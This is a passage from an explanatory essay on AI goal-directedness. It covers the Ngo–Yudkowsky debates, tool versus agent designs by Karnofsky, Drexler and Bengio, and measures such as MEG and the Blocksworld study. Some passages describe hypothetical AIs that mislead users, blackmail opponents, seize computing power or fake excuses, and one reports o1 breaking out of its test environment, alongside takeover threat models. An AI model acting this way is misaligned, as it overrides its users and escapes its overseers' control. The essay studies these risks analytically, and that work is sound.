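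Ngo also proposed a planner that only answers questions about imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be noticeably safer, but pointed out that someone could make it dangerous just by describing the real situation to it. Soares noted that the planner would still only describe plans, while an agent would carry them out. Shah thought this difference might matter a good deal. If people carry out the plans, a plan can cause a disaster only if it is complicated enough that they don't realise what it will lead to.

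Shah's point implies a practical threshold, but Yudkowsky answered that any plan powerful enough to save the world would be too complicated to check. For example, nobody could read millions of instructions for placing trillions of atoms and understand what they were all for. He is probably right about that plan, but Ngo and Shah were hoping for help with research, where people might be able to check one result at a time.

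### From a chess game to the galaxy

In January 2022 the blogger Raemon tried to explain Yudkowsky's view in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks us to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Almost everything is easier with more money, equipment and influence, so most of the plans near the top involve acquiring them. Describing a plan that pursues a goal effectively takes little information, but describing everything people care about takes a lot, so most of the effective plans would harm people along the way.

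Suppose researchers build an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, and ask it for a plan. Wentworth thinks it is far too optimistic to expect about half of its first 100 suggestions to be reasonable, because good plans are such a small fraction of those that work. Checking every plan before using it might not help, since the researchers would have to read a great many and might not recognise the harmful ones. In his view, the danger comes from how hard it is to find a good plan, even if the AI never acts.

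Ngo replied by placing "cure cancer" in a series of tasks: win a chess game against a grandmaster, write a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solve the Riemann hypothesis, found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the United States, solve the alignment problem and take over the galaxy. Wentworth's argument has the same form for all of them. But it clearly fails for chess, because people have built programs that beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo thought it very likely failed for poetry and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. He therefore asked what, other than the argument's form, determines where it begins to hold.

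One commenter suggested that a task is safe if it is easy enough or isolated enough from the real world. Judging by difficulty alone gives the wrong answers. Very few people can beat a grandmaster, yet chess programs do it safely. If curing cancer is dangerous because it is hard, then proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1859, should be dangerous too. But both Ngo and Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove it without causing a catastrophe. Ngo also asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half, twice or ten times that level, and nobody gave him a figure.

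Isolation works better because it correctly separates chess and the Riemann hypothesis, which are about abstract objects, from cancer, which involves patients, laboratories and money. But cancer research includes many tasks, some more isolated than others. An AI might predict a protein's shape, look for patterns in old medical records, choose the next experiment, run a clinical trial or persuade a government to pay for one. Each task involves more contact with the world than the one before, and there is no obvious point at which the AI becomes dangerous.

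How isolated a task is also depends on what the AI can do. A chess program can only choose legal moves. One commenter imagined an oracle that could give a chess player any advice and chose whatever made winning most likely. It tells the player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his affair has been discovered and loses on purpose. Similarly, an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis might first acquire more computing power, if it could do anything besides write proofs.

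Wentworth's own answer, that the danger lies in the search for plans, has the same complication. A search over legal chess moves can't turn up anything that hurts anyone, but a search over everything that might lead to a win includes blackmail and drugging the opponent. Searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among possible proofs is harmless, and a computer can check each one, but a search over ways to obtain a proof might include stealing computers. Searching through molecules to test against cancer is much safer than searching through everything that anyone could do about cancer. The argument therefore explains why chess programs are safe and why a wider search is riskier, but it doesn't identify the point at which a search becomes too wide.

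It also matters how the AI finds its plans. If only one effective plan in a million were acceptable, a researcher who read 100 chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an acceptable one. But a trained AI doesn't choose at random, and one that has learned from human writing might mostly suggest the sort of plan that people make. Raemon worried that training an oracle to give reasonable-sounding plans might only make the harmful ones harder to spot. That could happen, but we can't find out how often by counting the plans on Wentworth's list, because it depends on what training does to a particular system's engine.

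Another commenter thought that most worthwhile plans wouldn't fit on a list. Even in chess, nobody could write down a reply to every possible sequence of moves. A plan for a long research project would have to include steps like "look at the results and think again", and if an AI did that thinking, people would have to align it, whatever they called the oracle. The commenter allowed that cancer might be an exception, if very fast trial and error could cure it. This is a better argument for expecting useful AI to be agentic than counting plans is, because it explains why long projects require continual decisions. But it applies more strongly as projects get longer and less predictable, so it gives no reason to expect a sharp line either.

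Several commenters argued that a powerful enough AI would be unsafe even when playing chess, because it might seize resources or attack its opponent to be certain of winning. Ngo agreed, but he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task. A highly agentic AI would probably be dangerous whatever people asked it to do, so we can learn little from its behaviour about which tasks require such an AI. He pointed out that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution had made them better at the work of building civilisations. An AI with different training might do these things in the opposite order. One reader objected that the order might only reflect people's interests, since hardly anyone has made the Riemann hypothesis their main goal. A fair comparison of the two abilities would require knowing how soon humans could have solved it if they had all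 been trying.

One commenter used the billion-dollar company example to look for the point where planning becomes dangerous. A specialised program might make the money just by trading shares. If it also had to sell a real product in a competitive industry, it would have to outwit people, and the commenter thought it would then be close to realising that it could outwit humans in general. But the commenter also noted that an AI could realise it would gain by betraying people and still be too weak to succeed. How much stronger it would need to be depends partly on what people do to protect themselves.

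### Looking for a prediction

In another conversation in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction they disagreed on. Ngo expected that AI would become better at scientific research than a village idiot before anyone built AGI. If narrow AI could never match the best human scientists, as Yudkowsky believed, its limit would then have to fall between the village idiot and Einstein. Both have general intelligence and very similar brains, so Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to fall in such a narrow gap.

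Yudkowsky accepted that the gap might be a little wider than he used to think, because AI had taken a couple of years to go from professional level at Go to beating everyone. But he suspected that the limit was below even the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction and suggested testing it by giving someone in the bottom tenth for intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking that person and GPT-3 the same questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that good answers wouldn't show much. He thought GPT-3 had read far more than such a person but understood less deeply. A later model, he thought, might even hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by repeating points it had read, and still be unable to do science or invent the first stone axe.

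Ngo observed that this made it hard to find a test. Ruthenis's claim that language models only fill in forms has much the same problem, because an impressive answer might always be a copy. AI's success in mathematics since then, such as the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, does not show which of the two men was right, because Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general, and Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics. Success in a science where the AI has to design its own experiments would be more informative.

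They also disagreed about how often to expect thresholds. Yudkowsky said that complicated systems usually have some parts that change smoothly and others that change suddenly. He thought human history had a threshold of something like communication or culture, so he expected the history of AI to have surprising thresholds too. Ngo replied that people would fill the gaps by doing whatever AI couldn't. He thought culture had changed our ancestors abruptly because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, and that they would otherwise have developed more gradually.

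This is a good reason to expect AI's *effects* to be gradual while people and AI work together. A company whose AI can write reports but not check them can pay someone to check them, and replace that person when the AI improves. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and expected early AI to add one ability at a time to industries that people mostly ran. But once AI can do the whole job, no part of it is left for people to do, so he could still expect a sudden change then.

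In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced as an attempt to warn the widest possible audience about superintelligent AI. Ngo had begun the 2021 debate by agreeing that an AI of unlimited ability would be very difficult to align. The warning in the book's title is therefore compatible with his hope that weaker AI could do a lot of useful research first.

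## Designs for capable tools that are not agents

Ngo hoped that AI could do useful research before it became dangerous. One way to make this more likely is to build AI as a tool, which supplies information and leaves people to act on it. If capability itself pushes a system across a threshold of goal-directedness, nobody can build a very capable tool. Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed a design meant to show that such a tool is possible.

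Some critics of these designs say that people will build agents because agents are more useful than tools. Others say that tools above a certain level of ability are impossible. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the second implies a threshold. People could prefer to build agents even if highly capable tools were possible.

### Karnofsky's map service

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, did not recommend the institute that later became MIRI. One of his objections was that its staff seemed to assume any AGI would be an agent. The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his essay, whose main example is Google Maps.

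Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who doesn't like it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

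A route planner might score the trains, the coaches and the drive from Leeds to Edinburgh, then put the 8:15 train at the top of the list. An agent with the same scores would buy the ticket. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose which of the two to build, because scoring and acting are separate steps in almost all modern software.

The tool isn't instructed to get her to Edinburgh. It might misunderstand her request and rank the wrong train first, but it has no reason to trick her into taking the 8:15. Karnofsky contrasted this kind of tool with an oracle, which is usually pictured as an AI with its own aims that people have locked in a box. If his tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. If people used it to improve AI, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

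Yudkowsky replied that some of these steps are harder than they sound. No program can go through every possible action for a hard problem and report the best one, as the program Karnofsky sketched would have to. Everyone knows exactly what each turn of a Rubik's Cube does, but by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that a planner able to outdo humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

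He also worried about the display. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody could read. A planner for difficult problems would have to select what to show people, so its makers would need some way to score explanations. If they scored the route planner by how closely the traveller's expectations match what happens, it might recommend a slow coach because the coach's arrival time is the easiest to predict. If they scored it by how happy she is on arrival, it might mislead her into choosing the route she will enjoy most. In both cases, the planner selects its explanation by predicting the effect on her, which is the kind of search Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

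This is a good reason not to assume that displaying a plan is harmless. But Yudkowsky argued that a safe tool would be hard to design, not impossible, and said he didn't mean to deny completely that tools might be safer than agents. His other main point was that most software acts without waiting for approval. A car's stability control, for example, makes corrections without asking the driver first. That is a reason to expect people to want agents, but it has no bearing on how capable a tool could become.

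### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the picture of AGI as a single agent with a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. His main example was translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry to do its job well. But if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, any computing it spends on something else counts against it. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to pursue strategies of its own.

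The collection is general because one of its services develops new ones. If the route planner can't handle ferries, a development service can train a planner that can, and people can test it before anyone uses it. No planner has to modify itself. Drexler applied the same idea to curing cancer, a standard example in arguments that danger lies in the search for plans. He expected separate services to model cells, analyse experiments and compare proposals. Doctors, patients and regulators would still make many decisions, often because the law requires it.

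Drexler also proposed a way to discourage misleading advice, which was to score a planner on how well its plan would go *if* the user followed it. Suppose a journey is worth 10 points to a traveller if she takes it and nothing if she stays at home. If the planner describes the journey honestly, there is a 60 per cent chance that she goes, so the advice is worth 6 points on average. Exaggerating raises the chance to 90 per cent and the average to 9. A planner scored on what actually happens therefore does better by exaggerating. Under Drexler's proposal, it scores 10 with either description, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

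If developers estimated this figure only from people who had chosen a route, the planner could raise the score of a steep footpath by describing it so alarmingly that only the fittest walkers took it. Drexler warned that competition might favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe, and that less powerful ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he didn't see how to divide this between a service that understands ideas and a service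 that writes essays. Developers could let the parts learn to work together, without specifying what each one does. But we could then describe each lobe of a human brain as a service too, and a brain can have dangerous goals.

Ngo also argued that something has to decide which services to use for a new task. This overseer would need to understand the world broadly, make complex plans and follow them for as long as they took. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would reply by building the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement would be about how well such a system could compete. The system would still be a tool even if it competed poorly.

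They also disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Ngo expected companies to drop a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI's advice. Drexler accepted that the need for speed would push people to hand over trading and missile defence to AI, but he thought they would keep control of long-term strategy. He argued that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that people usually have time to choose between them.

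Four years later, Drexler reconsidered his proposal in light of language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise and write code. He admitted this greatly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. But people were still mostly using these models for one bounded job at a time, and he thought their generality made them easier to specialise. If so, a system can have very general abilities and still work as a bounded tool.

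### Bengio's Scientist AI

Language models create another difficulty for anyone who wants a tool rather than an agent. They learn to predict text written by people, who have goals, so they can also imitate someone pursuing a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes avoiding this with a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict without having goals of its own.

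It has two parts. One is a model of the world, which produces possible explanations of the evidence and estimates how likely each one is. The other answers questions by combining what the explanations predict. Suppose the 8:15 is running late. There is a 70 per cent chance of a signal fault, in which case the traveller has a 20 per cent chance of reaching Edinburgh by noon. There is a 30 per cent chance that the driver was late for work, in which case her chance is 90 per cent. Her overall chance is therefore

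0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

The Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to be explained. If a passenger complains online that the 8:15 train is always late, it would consider whether the train is often late or the passenger had a bad morning, rather than learn to make similar complaints. Its training would reward it for matching the probabilities that the evidence supports, so changing the world would not increase its reward. Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high.

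Predictions can change the world even if nobody intends them to. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might therefore learn to make forecasts that are self-fulfilling. Stuart Armstrong suggested scoring a system's answers only when nobody reads them, so that it can't improve its score by influencing people.

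People could also easily turn a very good predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make her rich, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same automatically. But this depends on how people use the predictor, and doesn't show that the predictor itself has goals.

A more serious problem is that no real system can consider every explanation. It has to choose which ones to examine and how long to spend on each, and choosing well might require planning. The 2025 paper proposed a design, not a finished system, and that June Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. People would have to build a Scientist AI to find out whether it could become very capable without learning to plan.

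### Why choosing helps

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both economically and intellectually. The economic argument is that people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests for teams of people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake.

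The intellectual argument is that a system gets better results if it can choose what to do while it learns and thinks. It might choose which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from or how to design its own network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had reached.

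The route planner can benefit in the same way. Suppose it has to find the latest minute at which the traveller can leave home and still catch the 8:15, and there are 64 possibilities. If it can choose which minutes to test in a simulation, it can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining possibilities with each test, so it needs six tests. If it has to learn from journeys that started at random times, it will usually need dozens of journeys.

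Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when acting helps, must be at least as good as the best tool. His reason was that an agent can always act like a tool by only answering questions. He allowed that someone could accept this and still think that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

The proof does not limit how capable a tool can be. If a brilliant agent can restrict itself to answering questions, then a brilliant system can behave like a tool. Such a system may still choose its answers to further some goal, which is why Karnofsky distinguished his tool from a boxed oracle. Anyone who thinks very capable tools are impossible therefore has to show something about their internal workings, namely that no system can answer hard questions well without aims that extend beyond the answer.

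Gwern's examples don't show a threshold. A planner that picks its own six tests is choosing actions by their expected results, so it is already consequentialist in a small way, but it is only trying to find one number. As one reader who worked in high-speed trading pointed out, picking training examples is very far from full autonomy. Gwern's argument is a strong reason to expect developers to give AI more and more choices. But Gwern describes those choices as many separate improvements, which suggests a gradual increase in goal-directedness rather than a threshold.

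Another commenter compared agency to Turing completeness, because both tend to appear in complicated systems whether or not anyone wants them. The commenter thought language models had shown that the line between tool and agent is "slippery and unprincipled." If so, keeping a capable system a tool could be very difficult. But the comparison fits poorly with the claim that the line is slippery, because Turing completeness has an exact definition.

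### Upgrading the route planner

A tool might even recommend that its user make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, argues that a tool that has to find the best plan will identify itself as one of the most useful resources available. If the traveller asks how to stop missing meetings, the planner might suggest that she give it access to her calendar and her bank card. She could then upgrade it gradually.

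| What the planner can now do | What is new |
|---|---|
| Rank routes from a stored timetable | It compares predicted results and displays them |
| Look up live times and prices | It chooses some actions, but only to gather information |
| Book a ticket after she presses "yes" | It affects the world, with her consent each time |
| Book without asking, up to £150 | Nobody checks its choice before it takes effect |
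| Replace a booking when a train is cancelled | It revises its own plan and keeps going until she arrives |
| Make sure the meeting goes well, by any means it can find | It can look for solutions that have nothing to do with travel |

On Karnofsky's account, a planner stops being a tool when it carries out its choice without asking. This line is fairly sharp, but crossing it takes very little ability. A bank's standing order pays the rent every month without asking, and its behaviour is no cause for concern. Capability doesn't force a system across the line either, since even an extremely capable planner could still wait for a user's approval.

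If the threshold is ranking predicted results, the planner had passed it before she made any upgrades. On Gwern's account, the planner's agency starts to increase when it chooses its own queries. On Dennett's, saying that the planner *wants* to get her to Edinburgh becomes much more useful once it can replace a cancelled train, because she can then predict that it will find another way there, even if she doesn't know which. Drexler could still call it a bounded service at that point, because its job ends when she arrives.

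The last upgrade affects safety the most, since the planner might now ring her client with a false excuse to get the meeting moved. But she could make this upgrade gradually, letting the planner book hotels, then send messages, then rearrange her diary, with each addition widening its search a little. How far she can safely go depends partly on which mistakes she can undo, so it makes sense to let the planner buy refundable tickets long before letting it cancel meetings.

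Developers have moved general models up this table. Soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone connected it to a computer's command line to see whether it could work by itself. OpenAI's Operator, released in 2025, could use a web browser to shop and make bookings, but it was designed to ask for approval before placing an order. Programming assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can ask before running a command or carry on alone, depending on the settings, so the same model can be used as a tool or as an agent. Companies also use narrower models to screen what a general model receives and produces. This is similar to Bengio's idea of a guardrail, although these models are not Scientist AIs.

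*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives two reasons for this trend. Companies build agents because customers want them, and training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their makers intend. Commercial demand is enough to explain why Operator exists. The claim about training is closer to a threshold claim, and the supplement supports it with OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 was already an agent in that test, with a task to complete and the ability to run commands. The case shows that an agent may use methods nobody expected, but not that a system which can only display answers would become an agent as it improved.

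Asking for approval also works less well as people come to trust the system. Gwern expected users to check a tool's answers less as they relied on it more. If the traveller has approved 200 sensible bookings, she may press "yes" to the next one without reading it. The planner would then be deciding how she travels, even though its software hadn't changed.

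## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

We could look for a threshold by upgrading a route planner step by step and scoring its goal-directedness after each upgrade. A sudden rise in the score might mean that the planner had become a different kind of system, but a score can also jump, or climb smoothly, because of how it is defined. Before using a score this way, we need to know which of its changes come from the system and which come from the formula.

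### Predicting where a mouse will go

MacDermott and colleagues developed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better we can predict what a system will do by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and then moves left or right. Supposing that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting it, so they consider every success rate it could have. For each rate, they take the most random behaviour that would produce it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) They then use whichever of these patterns predicts the real mouse best:

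MEG = the maximum, over all patterns *q*, of the average of [log₂ *q*(action) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here *q*(action) is the probability the pattern assigned to the action the mouse took, and *n* is the number of actions available. If the mouse makes several decisions, we add the terms for all of them.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best pattern also gives this an 80 per cent chance, while random guessing gives it 50 per cent. Each time the mouse goes the right way, the pattern gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, over guessing. Each time the mouse goes the wrong way, the pattern loses about 1.32 bits. The average is

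0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a mouse wouldn't avoid cheese that consistently by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make this mouse's score negative instead. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score.

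The highest possible score depends on how much there is to decide. A route planner that always picks the best of 64 departure times scores 6 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's scale of optimisation power. Scores also add up over successive choices. A mouse that goes the right way 55 per cent of the time scores less than a hundredth of a bit per choice, but about 7 bits over 1,000 choices. A perfect mouse that chooses once scores 1 bit. If developers test each new AI on longer tasks than the last, MEG may rise from one AI to the next even if the newer ones are no better at choosing.

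### Why the curve has no break

As the mouse improves from 50 to 100 per cent, its score rises continuously but unevenly, with the last five percentage points adding about as much as the first thirty. The logarithm in the formula produces both features, and would do so for a chess program or a person too. A gradualist therefore can't use the shape of this curve as evidence.

The formula doesn't rule out sudden changes either. If a mouse went from choosing at random to choosing perfectly overnight, its score would jump from 0 to 1. To learn anything about a threshold, researchers would have to score a series of real systems and plot the scores against the systems' ability or training time.

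MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 40 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The agents behaved perfectly except for a set share of random moves. As the researchers raised that share from 10 to 90 per cent, the agents' MEG scores fell towards zero. This is a useful check that the measure works as intended, but it doesn't show how goal-directedness develops, because the researchers chose the amount of randomness.

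MEG can also jump when a system has hardly changed, because it depends on the situations the system meets. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical systems can get very different scores. Suppose two mice would behave the same way everywhere except at the first fork. One turns left into a corridor, where it follows the smell of cheese at every junction. The other turns right into a room where either mouse would wander about. If training made the second mouse turn left instead, its score would jump, though it would be no better at finding cheese from anywhere else.

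They also prove a result about goals that take a long time to reach. If a system can affect next week only through what it does to the world by tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. Testers therefore needn't watch a system for years to find signs of a long-term aim. But a high score for a short-term goal doesn't imply a high score for a long-term one. A man who always fills his car with petrol may be planning a long journey or may just like a full tank, and his score for having a full tank is high either way. Testers therefore can't tell from a high score on a short test whether a system has the kind of lasting ambition that Ruthenis expected or only an objective that ends with the task.

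Applying MEG to language models is harder. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, we can predict it perfectly by supposing that its goal is to write exactly what it writes. To avoid this trivial result, testers have to consider goals about something outside the text that the text affects, such as whether a customer buys a product. They also have to be able to test other behaviour in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that complicated environments may require too much computation.

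### Separating effort from ability

A clumsy mouse that is desperate for cheese and a skilful mouse that isn't very hungry might both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and MEG would give them the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve the goal it is given:

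goal-directedness = (achieved − chance) ÷ (attainable − chance)

"Achieved" is the model's average result, "chance" is the result of acting at random, and "attainable" is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. If chance gives 2 points, full use of its abilities would give 10, and the model gets 7, its score is (7 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.625. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, which can be much higher than the score of a strong model that doesn't.

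Finding the attainable result is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into smaller ones, tested the model on each separately, and then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is off by about 10 per cent.

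| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, although some actions go wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them |

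For Information Gathering, for example, they first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the model built shorter towers than the simulated builder, it wasn't using its full ability to measure.

The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Most of the other models fell further short. The study gives the scores only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the exact gaps.

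The models' most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when finding the heights was only the first step in a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't come close to closing the gap.

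The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is decent evidence that the score reflects something about the models and isn't just noise.

If greater ability pushed systems across a threshold of goal-directedness, we might expect this score to rise with ability. Everitt and colleagues found no strong link between the two. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was all they had to do. But they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but used nearly all the ability they had.

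This counts against a simple version of the threshold claim, in which every gain in ability makes a system more driven. But eight models are too few to rule out a trend, and the two that scored highest were among the newest. All eight may also be on the same side of any threshold. Yudkowsky could argue that stacking five blocks requires too little planning to reveal the abilities that worry him.

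The score's accuracy depends on the estimate of what a model could attain. If a model also failed to use its full ability when asked to measure a single block, the researchers would underestimate that ability and the model would look more goal-directed than it is. In the earlier example, if the model could have attained 12 points instead of 10, its score should have been 0.5. The researchers could also overestimate a model's ability, because it might be good at every part but not see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked for this in the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach.

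The study also measured only how hard each model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing so because of that training. Such a model could score low for building towers and would score high if the test measured how hard it tried to save time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* studies language models' own preferences, as opposed to those given in the user's instructions. It reports a consistent gap between these preferences and what the models do, across a range of recent models. The tests left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, so they can't show whether those models have the same gap.

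### Judging a model by its own map

Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the results of their actions, which made them hard to score. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time.

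The share of the model's moves that were the best available fell from 97 per cent on the smallest mazes to 79 per cent on the largest. By a behavioural measure, this would be a fall in goal-directedness. But a woman who walks to a shop without knowing it closed last week is still trying to buy something. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's wrong turns likewise came from false beliefs about the maze.

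A small network was trained to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps usually placed the model and the goal within a square or two of their true positions, but were much less reliable about the walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

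This figure needs some caution because there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some wrong moves would match a faulty map by luck. The researchers also tried altering the model's activity to shift the position it encoded for itself or the goal. This changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the map they reconstructed guides those moves.

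The same study also tested whether the model plans ahead. A second network could predict the model's next move two times in three from its activity just after it had finished reasoning. Using activity from before the reasoning, the network could predict all of the next five moves about 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve only 0.1 per cent, but moves in a maze often repeat, so guessing that the model would keep going in the same direction would also beat chance. These are signs of a plan that get weaker for moves further ahead, which fits the idea that planning comes in degrees. Because the study covered only one model, it can't show whether plans get longer gradually or suddenly as models improve.

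A poor map did not explain all of the model's errors. When the maze had a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts. They suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. An observer might conclude that the model wanted keys, or that it wanted to reach the goal and picked up keys out of habit.

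### How a policy might have come about

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from how a system's behaviour was produced. They consider three ways to produce a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a set of rewards at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best at earning them. The third is to put rewards in only a few places, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

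To score a policy, they choose two of these methods and divide the probability that the more goal-directed one produces the policy by the probability that the less goal-directed one does. If both methods are equally common, and a policy has a 90 per cent chance of having come from the more goal-directed one, its score is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A policy equally likely to have come from either scores 1.

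Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate them. They generated 10,000 miniature worlds, each with ten places and four possible actions, and gave half of them a policy that was best for some set of rewards and the other half a random policy. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same place. Policies that looked goal-directed tended to keep moving and to reach places with more ways out.

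They then trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B model further on maths problems. They corrected some versions on only one randomly chosen token per text, as a rough equivalent of rare rewards, and others on every token. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. When they tested it on models trained on a different set of problems, it placed those corrected on ten tokens per text between the other two kinds.

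A classifier trained on two groups will draw a boundary between them even if the real range is continuous, so the boundary is no evidence of a threshold. A classifier trained on photographs of toddlers and pensioners, for example, would separate them even though age is continuous. The position of the ten-token models suggests that the property the classifier detects comes in degrees. But it is unclear whether that property is goal-directedness, because correcting a model less often might change its internal activity in many ways without making it pursue anything more persistently.

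### Does the mouse want cheese or brie?

For all these measures, someone has to specify which goal, or which kind of training, counts. Rajcic and Søgaard think this makes an objective measurement impossible, mainly because we can always describe a goal in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry.

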